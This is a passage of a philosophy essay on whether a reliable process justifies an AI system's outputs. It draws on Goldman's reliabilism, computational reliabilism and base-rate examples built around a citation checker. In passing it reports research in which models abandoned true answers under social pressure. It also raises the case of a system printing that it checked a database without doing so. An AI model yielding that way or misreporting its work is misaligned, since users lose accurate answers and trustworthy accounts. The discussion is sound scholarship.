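# Whether an AI system's reliable process can justify its outputs, and how external audit should test it

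## What does it mean for a process to justify an output?

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, a belief or claim is justified when its truth is well supported. Philosophers disagree about where that support comes from. Process reliabilism, a leading theory, holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. People who defend an AI system's answer by describing the model, data or checks behind it rely on some version of this theory, usually implicitly.

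Suppose an AI system labels legal citations "genuine" or "fabricated". It has labeled 10,000 citations, 9,500 of them correctly, and with each label it outputs a statement that it checked the citation against a database. If a lawyer reads that a particular citation is genuine, does she have good reason to believe it?

### Truth, confidence and permission

A justified belief can be false. If the ruling in front of the lawyer is one of the 500 errors, her belief is wrong, though her grounds may be just as good as they would be for a correct ruling. A true belief can also lack justification. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Bob Beddor (2026) describes someone who believes, for no reason, that the number of stars in the universe is even, and happens to be right.

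Being confident in a belief does not justify it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated this in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) with a citizen so dazzled by the presidency that he could not doubt Nixon's honesty, even after the worst of the Watergate evidence came out. The same caution applies to an AI system's confidence. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) separates methods that estimate how certain a model is from methods that test whether its certainty matches its correctness. If the citation system printed "99% certain" beside every ruling, the lawyer would learn little until someone had counted how often such rulings were right.

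Epistemic justification covers only the support for an answer. Whether it is morally right to act on that answer also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Goldman compares "justified" with the moral term "right" because both are terms of appraisal, but they appraise different things. The lawyer may have excellent grounds for believing that a citation is genuine and still do wrong by filing it unread, because a mistake would harm her client. Conversely, a building manager may be right to evacuate over a bomb threat she has little reason to believe.

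### Goldman's principle

Goldman wanted to explain, without circularity, why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others not. Defining a justified belief as one with good grounds would leave "good grounds" just as much in need of explanation, so he limited his explanation to terms such as belief, truth and cause.

Goldman first considered some older accounts of justification, including the idea that a belief is justified if holding it guarantees its truth. His counterexample is a man named Humperdink, whose fraudulent logic teacher tells him that any "either/or" statement with at least 40 parts is very probably true. Humperdink applies this rule to a 40-part statement that includes "I exist". His belief cannot be false, since nobody can believe anything without existing. But he hasn't noticed this, and he believes the statement only because of the bogus rule. Goldman concluded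 that such accounts fail because they ignore what causes the belief.

Goldman proposed that a belief's justification is "a function of the reliability of the process or processes that cause it". He compared two groups of processes. Wishful thinking, confused reasoning, guesswork and hasty generalization produce a lot of error, and people judge the resulting beliefs unjustified. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection produce mostly true beliefs, which people judge justified. Suppose a lawyer believes that a citation is genuine because her deadline is tonight and she needs it to be genuine. Even if she is right this time, she would often be wrong if she judged many citations this way.

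As a first approximation, reliability is a truth ratio, the number of true outputs divided by the total. For the citation system, that is 9,500 / 10,000, or 0.95.

Goldman declined to say how high the ratio must be. He argued that the ordinary concept of justification is vague and that a faithful theory should be vague in the same place. The process need not be perfect, so justified beliefs can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that the threshold must be well above 0.5. Justification also comes in degrees. A hiker who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than one who glimpses it far away, and close looks are wrong less often than distant glimpses.

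"Tendency" can mean a frequency, the share of outputs that turn out true over the long run, or a propensity, which also covers cases that could have arisen but did not. Goldman left this open too, saying that people mostly assume the observed frequency would hold both in the long run and in realistic alternative circumstances. That assumption is fair for eyesight but much weaker for software, which a developer can replace overnight and which may be given a new kind of citation next month. A figure like 0.95 therefore means little unless we know the cases, conditions and period over which it was measured.

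Inference needs a refinement. Sound reasoning from false premises can easily lead to false conclusions, and it would be odd to blame the reasoning. Goldman therefore calls a process conditionally reliable when a sufficient proportion of its outputs are true given that its inputs are true. His theory then has two parts:

- A belief from a process that takes no other beliefs as input, such as perception, is justified if the process is reliable outright.
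- A belief from a process that works on other beliefs, such as inference, is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from are themselves justified.

Similarly, checking a citation against a database might be an excellent procedure if the entries are correct and complete. But if the database has gaps, even a flawless comparison will label genuine cases as fabricated.

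Goldman concedes in a note that a long series of fairly reliable steps can satisfy the two rules and still be very unreliable as a whole. Suppose that each step in a chain is right 95% of the time, that errors are independent, and that a single error spoils the result. After 14 steps the chain is right less than half the time (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49), although every step passes the test. Goldman replies that he was describing the ordinary concept of justification, which people formed without thinking about such chains, and that a stricter theory could tighten the rules. This reply is reasonable for his purpose, but it is less helpful to anyone assessing a system that works through dozens of steps, who should measure the reliability of the whole chain.

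### Tokens and types

When the system rules on one citation, that run is a process token. A token gives only one answer, right or wrong, so only a process type, a repeatable kind of run, can have a truth ratio. For this reason, Goldman treats processes as types and compares them to functions that turn inputs into outputs.

To say "a reliable process produced this ruling" is to claim both that this run was of a certain type and that runs of that type are mostly right. Evidence for one claim may not bear on the other. Every run also belongs to many types at once. The lawyer's ruling is a ruling by this system, a ruling on an appeal-court citation, and perhaps a ruling made while the database was offline, and the share of correct rulings may differ widely among these types. This makes it hard to say which type counts, a puzzle philosophers call the generality problem.

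### Internalism, externalism and evidentialism

Goldman's theory does not require believers to know that their beliefs are justified. His typical case is a person who learned something from a compelling source, has since forgotten the source, and could not now defend the belief. On Goldman's view, the belief is still justified because of its history.

That makes the theory a form of externalism, which allows justification to depend on facts the believer may have no access to. Internalism ties justification to what the believer can access within her own mind, such as her experiences and reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* traces part of the dispute to the word "justification", which suggests being able to give good reasons, as internalists hold. The word can also mean whatever ties a belief firmly enough to the truth, which fits externalist theories. The article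 cautions against treating the whole debate as a disagreement about words.

Internalists and reliabilists can disagree about a case in which two lawyers receive identical printouts. One printout comes from the system with the 0.95 record, the other from a broken copy that rules at random, and neither lawyer can tell which they have. A typical internalist says that the lawyers are equally justified. A reliabilist can say that only the first is, but must then accept that luck partly determines who has justified beliefs, which Beddor acknowledges is disconcerting.

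The main rival to reliabilism is evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when the believer's total evidence supports it. Most evidentialists are internalists, though the definition doesn't require it. Beddor describes an advantage reliabilism has over evidentialism, which is that it explains why people who want true beliefs also want justified ones. A person who forms beliefs by reliable processes will mostly end up with true ones. Evidentialists can answer that a belief probable on the evidence is also likely to be true. But if the evidence is only how things seem from the inside, a belief can fit all of it and still come from a process that leads to falsehood far more often than truth. Evidentialists also need to explain what it is to have evidence, and what it is for evidence to support a belief, without relying on the idea of justification.

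*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the internalist reply that a reflective grasp of why a belief is likely to be true explains how human knowledge accumulates, and that outsourcing the truth to a reliable process does not. This reply has some force, since a lawyer whom a judge asks why she trusted a citation cannot answer with facts she has no access to. Beddor is only cautiously optimistic about reliabilism, and favours combining it with parts of evidentialism to meet some long-standing objections. In the citation case, the two camps want much the same thing. Reliabilists care about the system's truth ratio because it determines whether the belief is justified, and evidentialists care about a record of that ratio because it gives the lawyer evidence.

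### What is being justified?

Goldman wrote about human beliefs, but a language model outputs text. Applying his theory to a model therefore requires deciding what is to be justified: a belief of the system's own, the text as a public claim, or the belief a reader forms from it.

Whether language models have beliefs is unsettled. One view, interpretationism, holds that a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has that belief and is rational. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested models this way in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments) and gave each model 16 differently framed prompts about every case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of a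 model's answers they inferred its supposed degree of belief about each case, expressed as a single number, and used that number to predict its other answers. The predictions were good for the most capable models, scoring roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on an index of how often they ranked the answers correctly, and much poorer for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting capable models, but set aside whether interpretationism is correct. They also leave open whether the belief would belong to the underlying model or only to a single conversation with it.

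Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, take the opposite view. They argue that a language model repeatedly samples the next piece of text from a learned probability distribution, and that nothing in this procedure treats a true continuation differently from a false one, so the model completes patterns and forms no beliefs. This will not persuade an interpretationist, who judges belief by behaviour. The argument also seems too quick, because the final sampling step does not settle what the computation before it represents. But someone who thinks belief requires more than predictability has no reason to be persuaded by Smolin and Wilder either.

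Other evidence concerns the stability of models' answers. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged models on five elementary facts, using eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Models abandoned or suspended their initial answers in some lines of conversation. Some agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user established that they were friends and that friends trust each other. Some of the newer models kept their initial answers for longer. Sokol and colleagues count this as evidence that, under the conditions tested, those facts are not core beliefs of the models, and say their argument does not require settling whether models have beliefs. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 105 people on the related question of whether language models know things. Among philosophers,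 54% said no and 11% said yes, while among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Knowledge is usually taken to require more than belief, and the respondents were judging the models of 2024.

The text can also be assessed as a public claim, whether or not anyone believes it yet. Goldman distinguishes a belief that someone holds and is justified in holding from a proposition that she would be justified in believing if she came to believe it by a reliable route open to her. If we extend the second notion to public claims, "this citation is genuine" is justified for a reader who has such a route to it, so its justification depends on the reader's position as well as on the machine.

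The main concern here is the reader's belief, which we can discuss without deciding whether machines have minds. The lawyer certainly has beliefs, and people offer her the reliable process as a reason to believe the output. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, asks how someone who reads a chatbot's output should decide whether to believe it, and argues that chatbots remain a new challenge despite the strategies people use with more familiar sources. Philosophers have not agreed on what kind of belief this is. It might resemble a belief taken from another person's testimony, or one read off an instrument such as a thermometer. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both models, while *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) sorts such beliefs by whether the recipient takes the output at face value.

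Goldman's 1979 theory needs some adjustment before it applies to the lawyer, because he limited belief-forming processes, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer's nervous system. On that reading, the software is part of her environment, and the process that must be reliable is her own habit of accepting what the system prints. The system's accuracy still matters, because it largely determines how often that habit leads her to the truth. A more recent position, computational reliabilism, extends the theory to the algorithm itself. On either view, the system's good record must be part of why she believes the ruling. If she accepts it only because her deadline is tonight, the 9,500 correct rulings do not justify her belief, even though they would have given her good grounds for it.

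Suppose she relies on what she has been given, which is a record of 9,500 correct rulings in 10,000 and a line of text about a database. The system could have got those 9,500 rulings right without ever opening the database, and the line could be true of every run even if the database had many gaps.

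## Does citing a reliable process justify what it produced?

On a reliabilist view, the system's good record can justify the lawyer's belief even if she could not defend it to a judge. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. An expert birdwatcher and a novice see the same bird, and both correctly believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the expert's belief is justified, because she is matching the bird against a large store of knowledge while the novice is guessing. She may still be unable to explain how she identified it. Smart and colleagues think a well-trained bird classifier is much like the expert, and that people who rely on machine learning without understanding it are implicitly reliabilists.

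Someone who says that an answer came from a reliable process is making an argument, which gives the listener a reason to believe the answer only if she has reason to believe the premises. A vendor could truthfully tell a lawyer "our system is reliable" and still give her no reason to believe the system's answer, because she has no grounds for believing him.

### The argument from process to output

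Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The process is right a proportion *r* of the time.
2. This output came from that process.
3. Nothing marks this output as unusual among the outputs of that process.
4. So this output is probably true, with a probability of about *r*.

This kind of inference is only meant to make its conclusion probable, so the premises can all be true and the conclusion false. I think the argument's form is sound when *r* is high, and any problems are usually in the premises.

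The first premise rests on a past record, but the lawyer needs to know how the system now performs on citations like hers. Smart and colleagues warn that an image classifier can be accurate on pictures like those in its training set and brittle on real scenes, and they advise users to keep checking that a model still fits the population it serves. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched, or nearly matched, the best diagnosis of local clinicians. Disagreeing with a clinician doesn't make the system wrong, but it does mean that the American record was a poor guide to performance there. Durán also points out that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the test data and tuning the model's settings. The lawyer should therefore ask who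 decided which of the 10,000 citations were genuine, and whether the developer had tuned the system on those same citations.

The second premise needs separate evidence. The record of 9,500 correct rulings comes from one version of the software and its database, and may not apply if the vendor has since changed either. The printed line about the database is weak evidence, because a system can print such a line without looking anything up.

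The third premise is easy to overlook. The figure *r* is the right probability for someone who knows only where an output came from, but the lawyer usually knows more. If the system labels a citation genuine but the cited ruling is dated next year, she has a defeater, a consideration that removes the justification her belief would otherwise have. An output can also be unusual without looking odd.

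### How a 95% record can yield a 28% verdict

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 citations were fabricated. The system caught 190 of them and missed 10. It also wrongly flagged 490 of the 9,800 genuine ones.

| | Labeled "fabricated" | Labeled "genuine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually fabricated | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Actually genuine | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The system classifies 190 + 9,310 = 9,500 citations correctly, or 95%. Its accuracy is also 95% for fabricated and genuine citations separately. But only 190 of the 680 citations it labels fabricated really are, about 28%, compared with 9,310 of the 9,320 it labels genuine, about 99.9%.

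The reason is the base rate, the share of citations that are fabricated to begin with. Here it is 2%. Genuine citations are so much more common that a 5% error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are fabrications to find. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

P(fabricated | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.019 / 0.068 ≈ 0.28

If 10% of the citations were fabricated, about 68% of the same software's "fabricated" verdicts would be correct, and if half were fabricated, 95% would be. So a court that used it only on citations a clerk already suspected could trust its flags much more than a firm that ran every brief through it could.

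In this case the first two premises are true and the third is false. "Fabricated" verdicts are a minority of the system's outputs and are right much less often than the rest, and the lawyer can see which verdict she has. She should use the 28% figure, which takes that verdict into account, and ignore the 95%. Anyone who defends the system by citing its reliability should give her a separate figure for each label.

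Overall accuracy can also mislead. A program that printed "genuine" every time, without reading anything, would be right in 9,800 of 10,000 cases, or 98%. It would be more accurate than the real system but would never catch a fabrication.

The flag is still useful. Before the system checks a citation, there is a 2% chance that it is fabricated, and a flag raises that chance fourteenfold, to about 28%. That is enough to justify looking the case up, but not enough to justify believing that it is fabricated, much less accusing opposing counsel of inventing it.

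### Computational reliabilism

The lawyer could in principle look up all 10,000 citations. Scientists who run large simulations often cannot check their results that way, and they cannot follow the computation either. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every element of it that matters for knowledge. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide this opacity into two problems. The computer may generate and discard steps too quickly for anyone to access them, and even with full access, nobody could survey them, that is, check every one in the time available. If justification required checking each step, hardly anyone could be justified in believing the result of a large simulation.

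Durán and Formanek's answer is computational reliabilism. They define a person's belief in a claim about a simulation's results as justified if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. This is Goldman's theory with a computer simulation in place of the belief-forming process. They think much of it also applies to other uses of computers.

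Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that a process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek think it therefore cannot explain why scientists put so much effort into testing their simulations. A simulation of housing segregation, for example, might start from a random arrangement of households. If the program that generates the arrangement is faulty, researchers cannot trust the results, however good the rest of the code is. Durán and Formanek accept that a researcher can be justified in believing a result without having checked the computation, but they add that if she holds that some method makes the simulation reliable, she must give reasons for thinking so. Those reasons will rely on further methods, which need reasons too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

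I think the second step is right for anyone who cites a process as a defence, and that it matters less than it seems that the chain of reasons has no end. A lawyer who doubts the system needs reasons she doubts less than the system. Looking up a sample of citations by hand would give her those, even if philosophers can still ask why she trusts her eyes.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability:

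- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it implements, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of populations linked by travel, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. They differed by 5% to 10% on how much of the population it would affect.
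- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which tells developers which techniques have worked before.
- Expert knowledge, both of the subject and of the software.

Durán and Formanek rate verification and validation as the strongest of these sources, because they depend on mathematics. They rate expert knowledge by itself as rather weak, because it can be idiosyncratic. They don't measure how much the sources differ in strength, and the ranking can change. For example, climate science relies more on experts because data for validation are scarce.

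Verification could show that the citation system compares citations with database entries correctly, but only validation would show that the database has gaps. In a robustness test, agreement between two citation checkers is weak evidence if both use the same database, because they would share its mistakes.

### Transparency and the three types of indicator

Durán's 2025 version extends the theory to algorithms in science, and to machine learning in particular. He contrasts it with justification by transparency, the view that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and she has reason to believe that explanation is correct. One tool for this, LIME, fits a simple model around a single prediction to estimate which inputs mattered. If an algorithm predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting for the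 prediction and the absence of fatigue as against it.

Durán objects that such an account is circular because it justifies an output by pointing to the same functions that produced it. That shows how the algorithm reached its answer, but not whether answers reached that way tend to be true. This seems right, since a perfectly legible program that compares citations with a bad database is still unreliable. But transparency can also expose a defect that a good record hides. Durán elsewhere mentions an image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Anyone who learned that would expect it to fail on a husky in the snow, however well it had scored so far. For the lawyer, inspecting the system might also be the quickest way to find out whether it opens the database at all.

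In place of transparency, Durán proposes that an output justifies belief if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm yields true outputs most of the time, which he understands as a propensity and not just a track record. For an algorithm to be reliable, its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using reliability indicators, which are methods, measures or practices that give grounds for thinking an algorithm reliable. He sorts these indicators into three types.

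The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error handling, data curation and validation. His cautionary example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to stop a software fault from harming patients.

The second type is computer-based scientific practice, meaning how well the algorithm incorporates the concepts and theories of its field. BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, organizes known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Its users used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a twin system that recommends the same drug from data analysis alone. He says researchers would not be justified in believing the twin at face value, though they might be after clinical trials.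 He makes the same complaint about a 2016 program said to recognize criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy.

The third type is the social construction of reliability, in which the relevant community debates, replicates and tests results. After the baricitinib announcement, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, especially if their immunity was already poor. The BenevolentAI team accepted limits on where its recommendation held.

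Durán concedes that he does not say how to weigh the indicators, which take precedence, or what to do when they conflict. His definition also leaves their role unclear. Suppose a careless programmer, following no good practice, happens to write a citation checker that is right 99.9% of the time and would stay that accurate. The checker is reliable if reliability is a propensity to produce truths, but not if reliability requires the indicators. It is better to treat the indicators as evidence of reliability. The checker is then reliable, but nobody has much reason to think so until someone tests it, which is the distinction between being justified and showing it.

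### The reader as part of the process

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism evaluates the reliability of the wrong process. The theory is about human beliefs, which a computer alone does not produce. A person has to read the output and decide what to conclude from it, so the process that must be reliable includes that person.

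Their example is a rescue robot that police might use to explore a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also draws a radiation map, which is designed for radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this could read a blank area as safe when the contamination is in another form. Both readers see the same output, but only the one who knows the system's limits forms beliefs reliably.

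Durán gives a supporting example, in which a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but physicians wrongly assumed that it reflected the same baseline of care for everyone. A doctor who took "low risk" to mean "needs less care" would have drawn a false and dangerous conclusion from a correct output.

How people use a system's verdicts can greatly affect how often they are right. Suppose three lawyers have the same system for checking citations and run it on the same 10,000 citations. The first believes every verdict and is right 9,500 times. The second ignores the verdicts, assumes that every citation is genuine, and is right 9,800 times. The third accepts the "genuine" verdicts but looks up the 680 flagged citations. If her lookups are always correct, she is right 9,990 times. The system's outputs are the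 same in all three cases, but its 95% accuracy matches only the first lawyer's.

Durán has since said that the process is wider than the algorithm and includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. Schmidt and Blatt reply that he doesn't work out what follows from this. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) partly do so in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, where they treat the person and the AI system, working under a fixed procedure, as a single process. They hold that a third party, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in believing the team's output if and only if that joint process is reliable.

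They propose complementarity as one indicator of this. A team achieves complementarity on a set of cases when it makes less error than either member would alone:

error(team) < min(error(human), error(AI))

The third lawyer's team qualifies if, without the software, she would have assumed that every citation was genuine. The team makes 10 errors, compared with 200 for her alone and 500 for the software alone. But if she would otherwise have looked up all 10,000 citations and made no mistakes, the team fails because of its 10 errors, even though it saves her 9,320 lookups. So the result depends heavily on what the person would have done without the software.

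Ferrario and colleagues count complementarity as evidence of reliability, but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A team with a perfect member cannot achieve complementarity but may still be reliable, and two very poor judges can achieve it and remain poor. The researchers want designers to report whether complementarity occurs, how large the gain is, whether it lasts, and what burdens it places on the people and organizations involved. Complementarity can be calculated only once the true answers are known, so it can support a belief about the next case only as part of a track record.

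Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covering more than 100 studies, in which human-AI teams often outperformed humans alone but did not, on average, outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone. On prediction tasks, the teams did worse on average than the better of the two. Saying that a human reviews every output is therefore a weak defence of a system unless someone has measured how the reviewed outputs turn out.

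### How reliable is reliable enough?

Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism sets no threshold for how often a process must produce true beliefs. They argue that this threshold should rise with the moral stakes, and that assessors should set separate limits for false positives and false negatives. They base this on pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical consequences can affect whether someone is justified or has knowledge.

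In the standard example, a woman drives past her bank on a Friday, sees a long queue and decides to come back on Saturday because she remembers that the bank is open then. If missing the deposit would cost her a small fine, people tend to say she knows it will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, they hesitate to say so, though her evidence is the same in both versions. Purists, who reject pragmatic encroachment, can say that her justification hasn't changed and that the stakes affect only whether she should act on it without checking.

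The purist view better fits the earlier distinction between justified belief and right action, and it handles the citation case well. Of the 9,320 citations labeled genuine, 10 are fabricated. If a lookup takes ten minutes and always exposes a fabrication, finding one takes about 155 hours of lookups on average. Checking a "genuine" citation is therefore worthwhile when filing a fabricated one would be worse than losing that much work. A lawyer who could be suspended for filing a fabricated case should probably check, and one drafting private notes shouldn't bother, though the probability of a fabrication is the same for both. A believer in encroachment would say that the first lawyer isn't yet justified, but would give her the same advice. On either view, a claim that a system is reliable enough has to specify what it is reliable enough for.

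Schmidt and Blatt add that higher stakes call for both a higher rate of true outputs and better reasons to think the process reliable. Most users cannot supply such reasons, so they will have to depend on certifying bodies. These bodies need to know the system's main design choices, because errors are hard to anticipate without some idea of how the system works. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency. Ferrario and colleagues accept a mild version of this. They treat knowledge of a system's internals as one way to support the case for its reliability, though often an optional one.

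Humphreys takes the point about stakes further, arguing that a single egregious error can be enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it barely changes the truth ratio. Durán's reply, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), uses the Ariane 5 rocket as one of its examples. The rocket's guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered and destroyed itself because a value for its horizontal velocity was too large for the software's number format.

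Durán's reply depends on whether a serious error recurs when the algorithm runs again under similar conditions. If it does not, it may be bad luck, and users can keep their opinion of the system. If it does, something is wrong with the indicators they relied on. These may have held only under certain conditions that no longer apply, as when a face-recognition system is used on people in surgical masks, and users should suspend judgment until those conditions return. A better indicator may be available, in which case it should replace the old one. Or an indicator may have been missing. For example, a program called NarxCare flagged a patient as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán thinks scrutiny by doctors and researchers is the best protection against such gaps.

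These rules are sensible for revising an opinion about a system after someone notices an error, but they do little to help the person who receives the error, because she has no sign that her case is an exception. Durán also acknowledges that nobody can rerun a rocket launch. Humphreys seems right that severity matters but wrong to treat it as part of reliability. It is clearer to report how often a system errs separately from how bad its errors are, because a single word such as "unreliable" doesn't show which is the problem.

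### Reliability and moral justification

Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable but opaque model can justify belief in its outputs, but they deny that this is enough when an output helps decide what happens to someone. They argue that a moral justification for such a decision requires that the person affected can contest it and that somebody is accountable for it. Courts, for example, have used risk scores that predict whether a prisoner will be re-arrested. A prisoner cannot present extenuating circumstances to a risk score, and a re-arrest rate among 10,000 prisoners does not explain why a particular prisoner is likely to offend. Smart and colleagues conclude that institutions should surround the model with human procedures for challenge and accountability, which they call a moral "wrapper".

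A reliabilist can accept all of this, because reliabilism is only about belief. The objection also allows reliable systems to be used in high-stakes decisions, provided that the safeguards around them exist and work. It applies to people who treat a model's 95% accuracy as an answer to whether it was fair to keep someone in prison.

But the two kinds of justification overlap more than Smart and colleagues suggest. A prisoner allowed to contest his score may show that he has since become paralysed, or that the file belongs to another man with the same name. Such facts bear on whether the prediction is true, and the argument's third premise assumes there are none. Likewise, a lawyer accused of citing a fabricated case can produce the ruling. Fairness requires a procedure that lets people respond, and such a procedure is also one of the few ways to discover that an output was unusual.

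## If reliability is enough, does anything go?

Critics complain that reliabilism is too permissive in two ways. First, it counts a belief as justified if its source is reliable, even if the believer has no reason to hold it. Second, it lets anyone defend any belief, however bizarre, by claiming that its source is reliable. These complaints need separate answers, because people can be justified without being able to show it, and can claim to be justified when they are not.

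### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described Norman, a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right. Norman has never checked them, and he has no evidence for or against clairvoyance, his own or anyone else's. When he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, he believes it. The process behind the belief is reliable, so under simple reliabilism the belief is justified, which BonJour thought was clearly wrong.

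BonJour argued, as Beddor sets it out, that Norman is unjustified whether he believes he is clairvoyant or has no view about his powers. If he believes he is clairvoyant and relies on that, his belief is irrational, and so is anything he bases on it, because he has no reason to think he has such a power or even that it is possible. If he has no view about his powers, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he should dismiss the thought as an unfounded hunch.

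A reliabilist can accept the first half of this argument. Under Goldman's rules, a conclusion inferred from an unjustified belief is also unjustified, so if Norman merely guessed that he was clairvoyant, his belief about the president is unjustified too. The second half assumes that a belief must make sense from the believer's own standpoint, which externalists deny. But the example is hard to dismiss, and most reliabilists have tried to explain why Norman seems unjustified instead of insisting that he is justified.

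In Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, which involves nothing supernatural, a man called Truetemp has what he thinks is routine brain surgery. Without telling him, the surgeon implants a device that measures the air temperature very accurately and gives him matching thoughts. After he leaves the hospital, the thought occurs to him that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes it without checking a thermometer. Ordinary people can't judge temperature that precisely, and he has no reason to think he is different.

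An opaque AI system can put its user in much the same position. Suppose the citation system appears overnight on the computer of a lawyer who has never heard of it, with no name, manual or record. It is as accurate as before, so its "genuine" labels are almost always right. She sees a citation labeled "genuine" and believes the label. If the relevant process is believing this system's "genuine" labels, simple reliabilism implies that she is justified, even though the program could be a prank for all she knows.

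### Restricting which processes count

Some replies keep the reliability requirement but limit which processes can justify a belief. Goldman proposed one in 1992, now called approved-list reliabilism. He suggested that people keep mental lists of reliable and unreliable processes, based on what they know of each process's track record. They call a belief justified if its source is on their approved list or closely resembles something on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to Norman. Few people have clairvoyance on either list, but many have extrasensory perception on the disapproved one, and Norman's power sounds similar enough that they would judge his belief unjustified.

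Truetemp's case is less clear because his device resembles both a thermometer and a voice in the head. For the lawyer, the verdict depends on who is evaluating her. A judge who has seen briefs full of invented cases may have legal AI on her disapproved list, while an engineer who has tested good citation checkers may not. This account plausibly explains why people disagree about AI systems, but it mainly describes how people apply the word "justified". It doesn't establish whether the lawyer should side with the judge or the engineer.

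The philosopher Jack Lyons looks at where a process came from. He argues that to be justified, a belief not based on inference must come from a "primal system", a cognitive system that developed through a mixture of learning and innate constraints and whose outputs do not result from reasoning the person can introspect. Eyesight qualifies, but Truetemp's implant doesn't, and neither does Norman's clairvoyance if he got it last week from radioactive waste. Lyons supports this with the example of Nyrmoon, an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance as an ordinary sense, and who seems justified in trusting it.

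Beddor answers with the case of Nyrmoon's cousin, who is born without the power but acquires an even better version an hour later from exposure to radioactive waste. He thinks her beliefs are just as justified as Nyrmoon's, which suggests that origin matters less than Lyons supposes. The test is also awkward to apply to AI. A trained neural network arguably meets both conditions, since nobody can introspect its reasoning, and its abilities come from learning within a built-in structure. But an inaccurate network would meet them too, so the lawyer can't use the test to decide whether to believe what she reads.

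Proper-function theories require a belief to come from a faculty that is working as it should. Alvin Plantinga supported such a requirement in his Gifford Lectures by arguing that a person can fulfil every intellectual duty and still have beliefs with almost no warrant, his term for what turns true belief into knowledge, because her mind is malfunctioning. On one common account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. If Norman's power is an accident, it has no function and his belief fails the test. Truetemp's belief passes because the surgeon designed his implant to report the temperature, and it does. The citation system passes for the same reason. But a function that somebody else gave a device is little help to a user who knows nothing about it.

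Under normal-worlds reliabilism, which Goldman proposed in 1986, a process's reliability depends on how it would perform in worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Most people believe that clairvoyance doesn't work, so it is unreliable in those worlds and Norman is unjustified. But people have no general beliefs about temperature implants, so it is unclear whether Truetemp is justified on this view. People do have general beliefs about AI systems, but these are unsettled. It would be strange if the lawyer became justified because public opinion of software had improved while the software stayed the same.

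### Defeaters

A more promising reply is that Norman has a defeater. Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed by now, because he would keep having inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. Since he hasn't noticed this, he should conclude that he probably isn't clairvoyant. Truetemp can similarly reason that he probably doesn't have a thermometer in his brain, since hardly anyone does.

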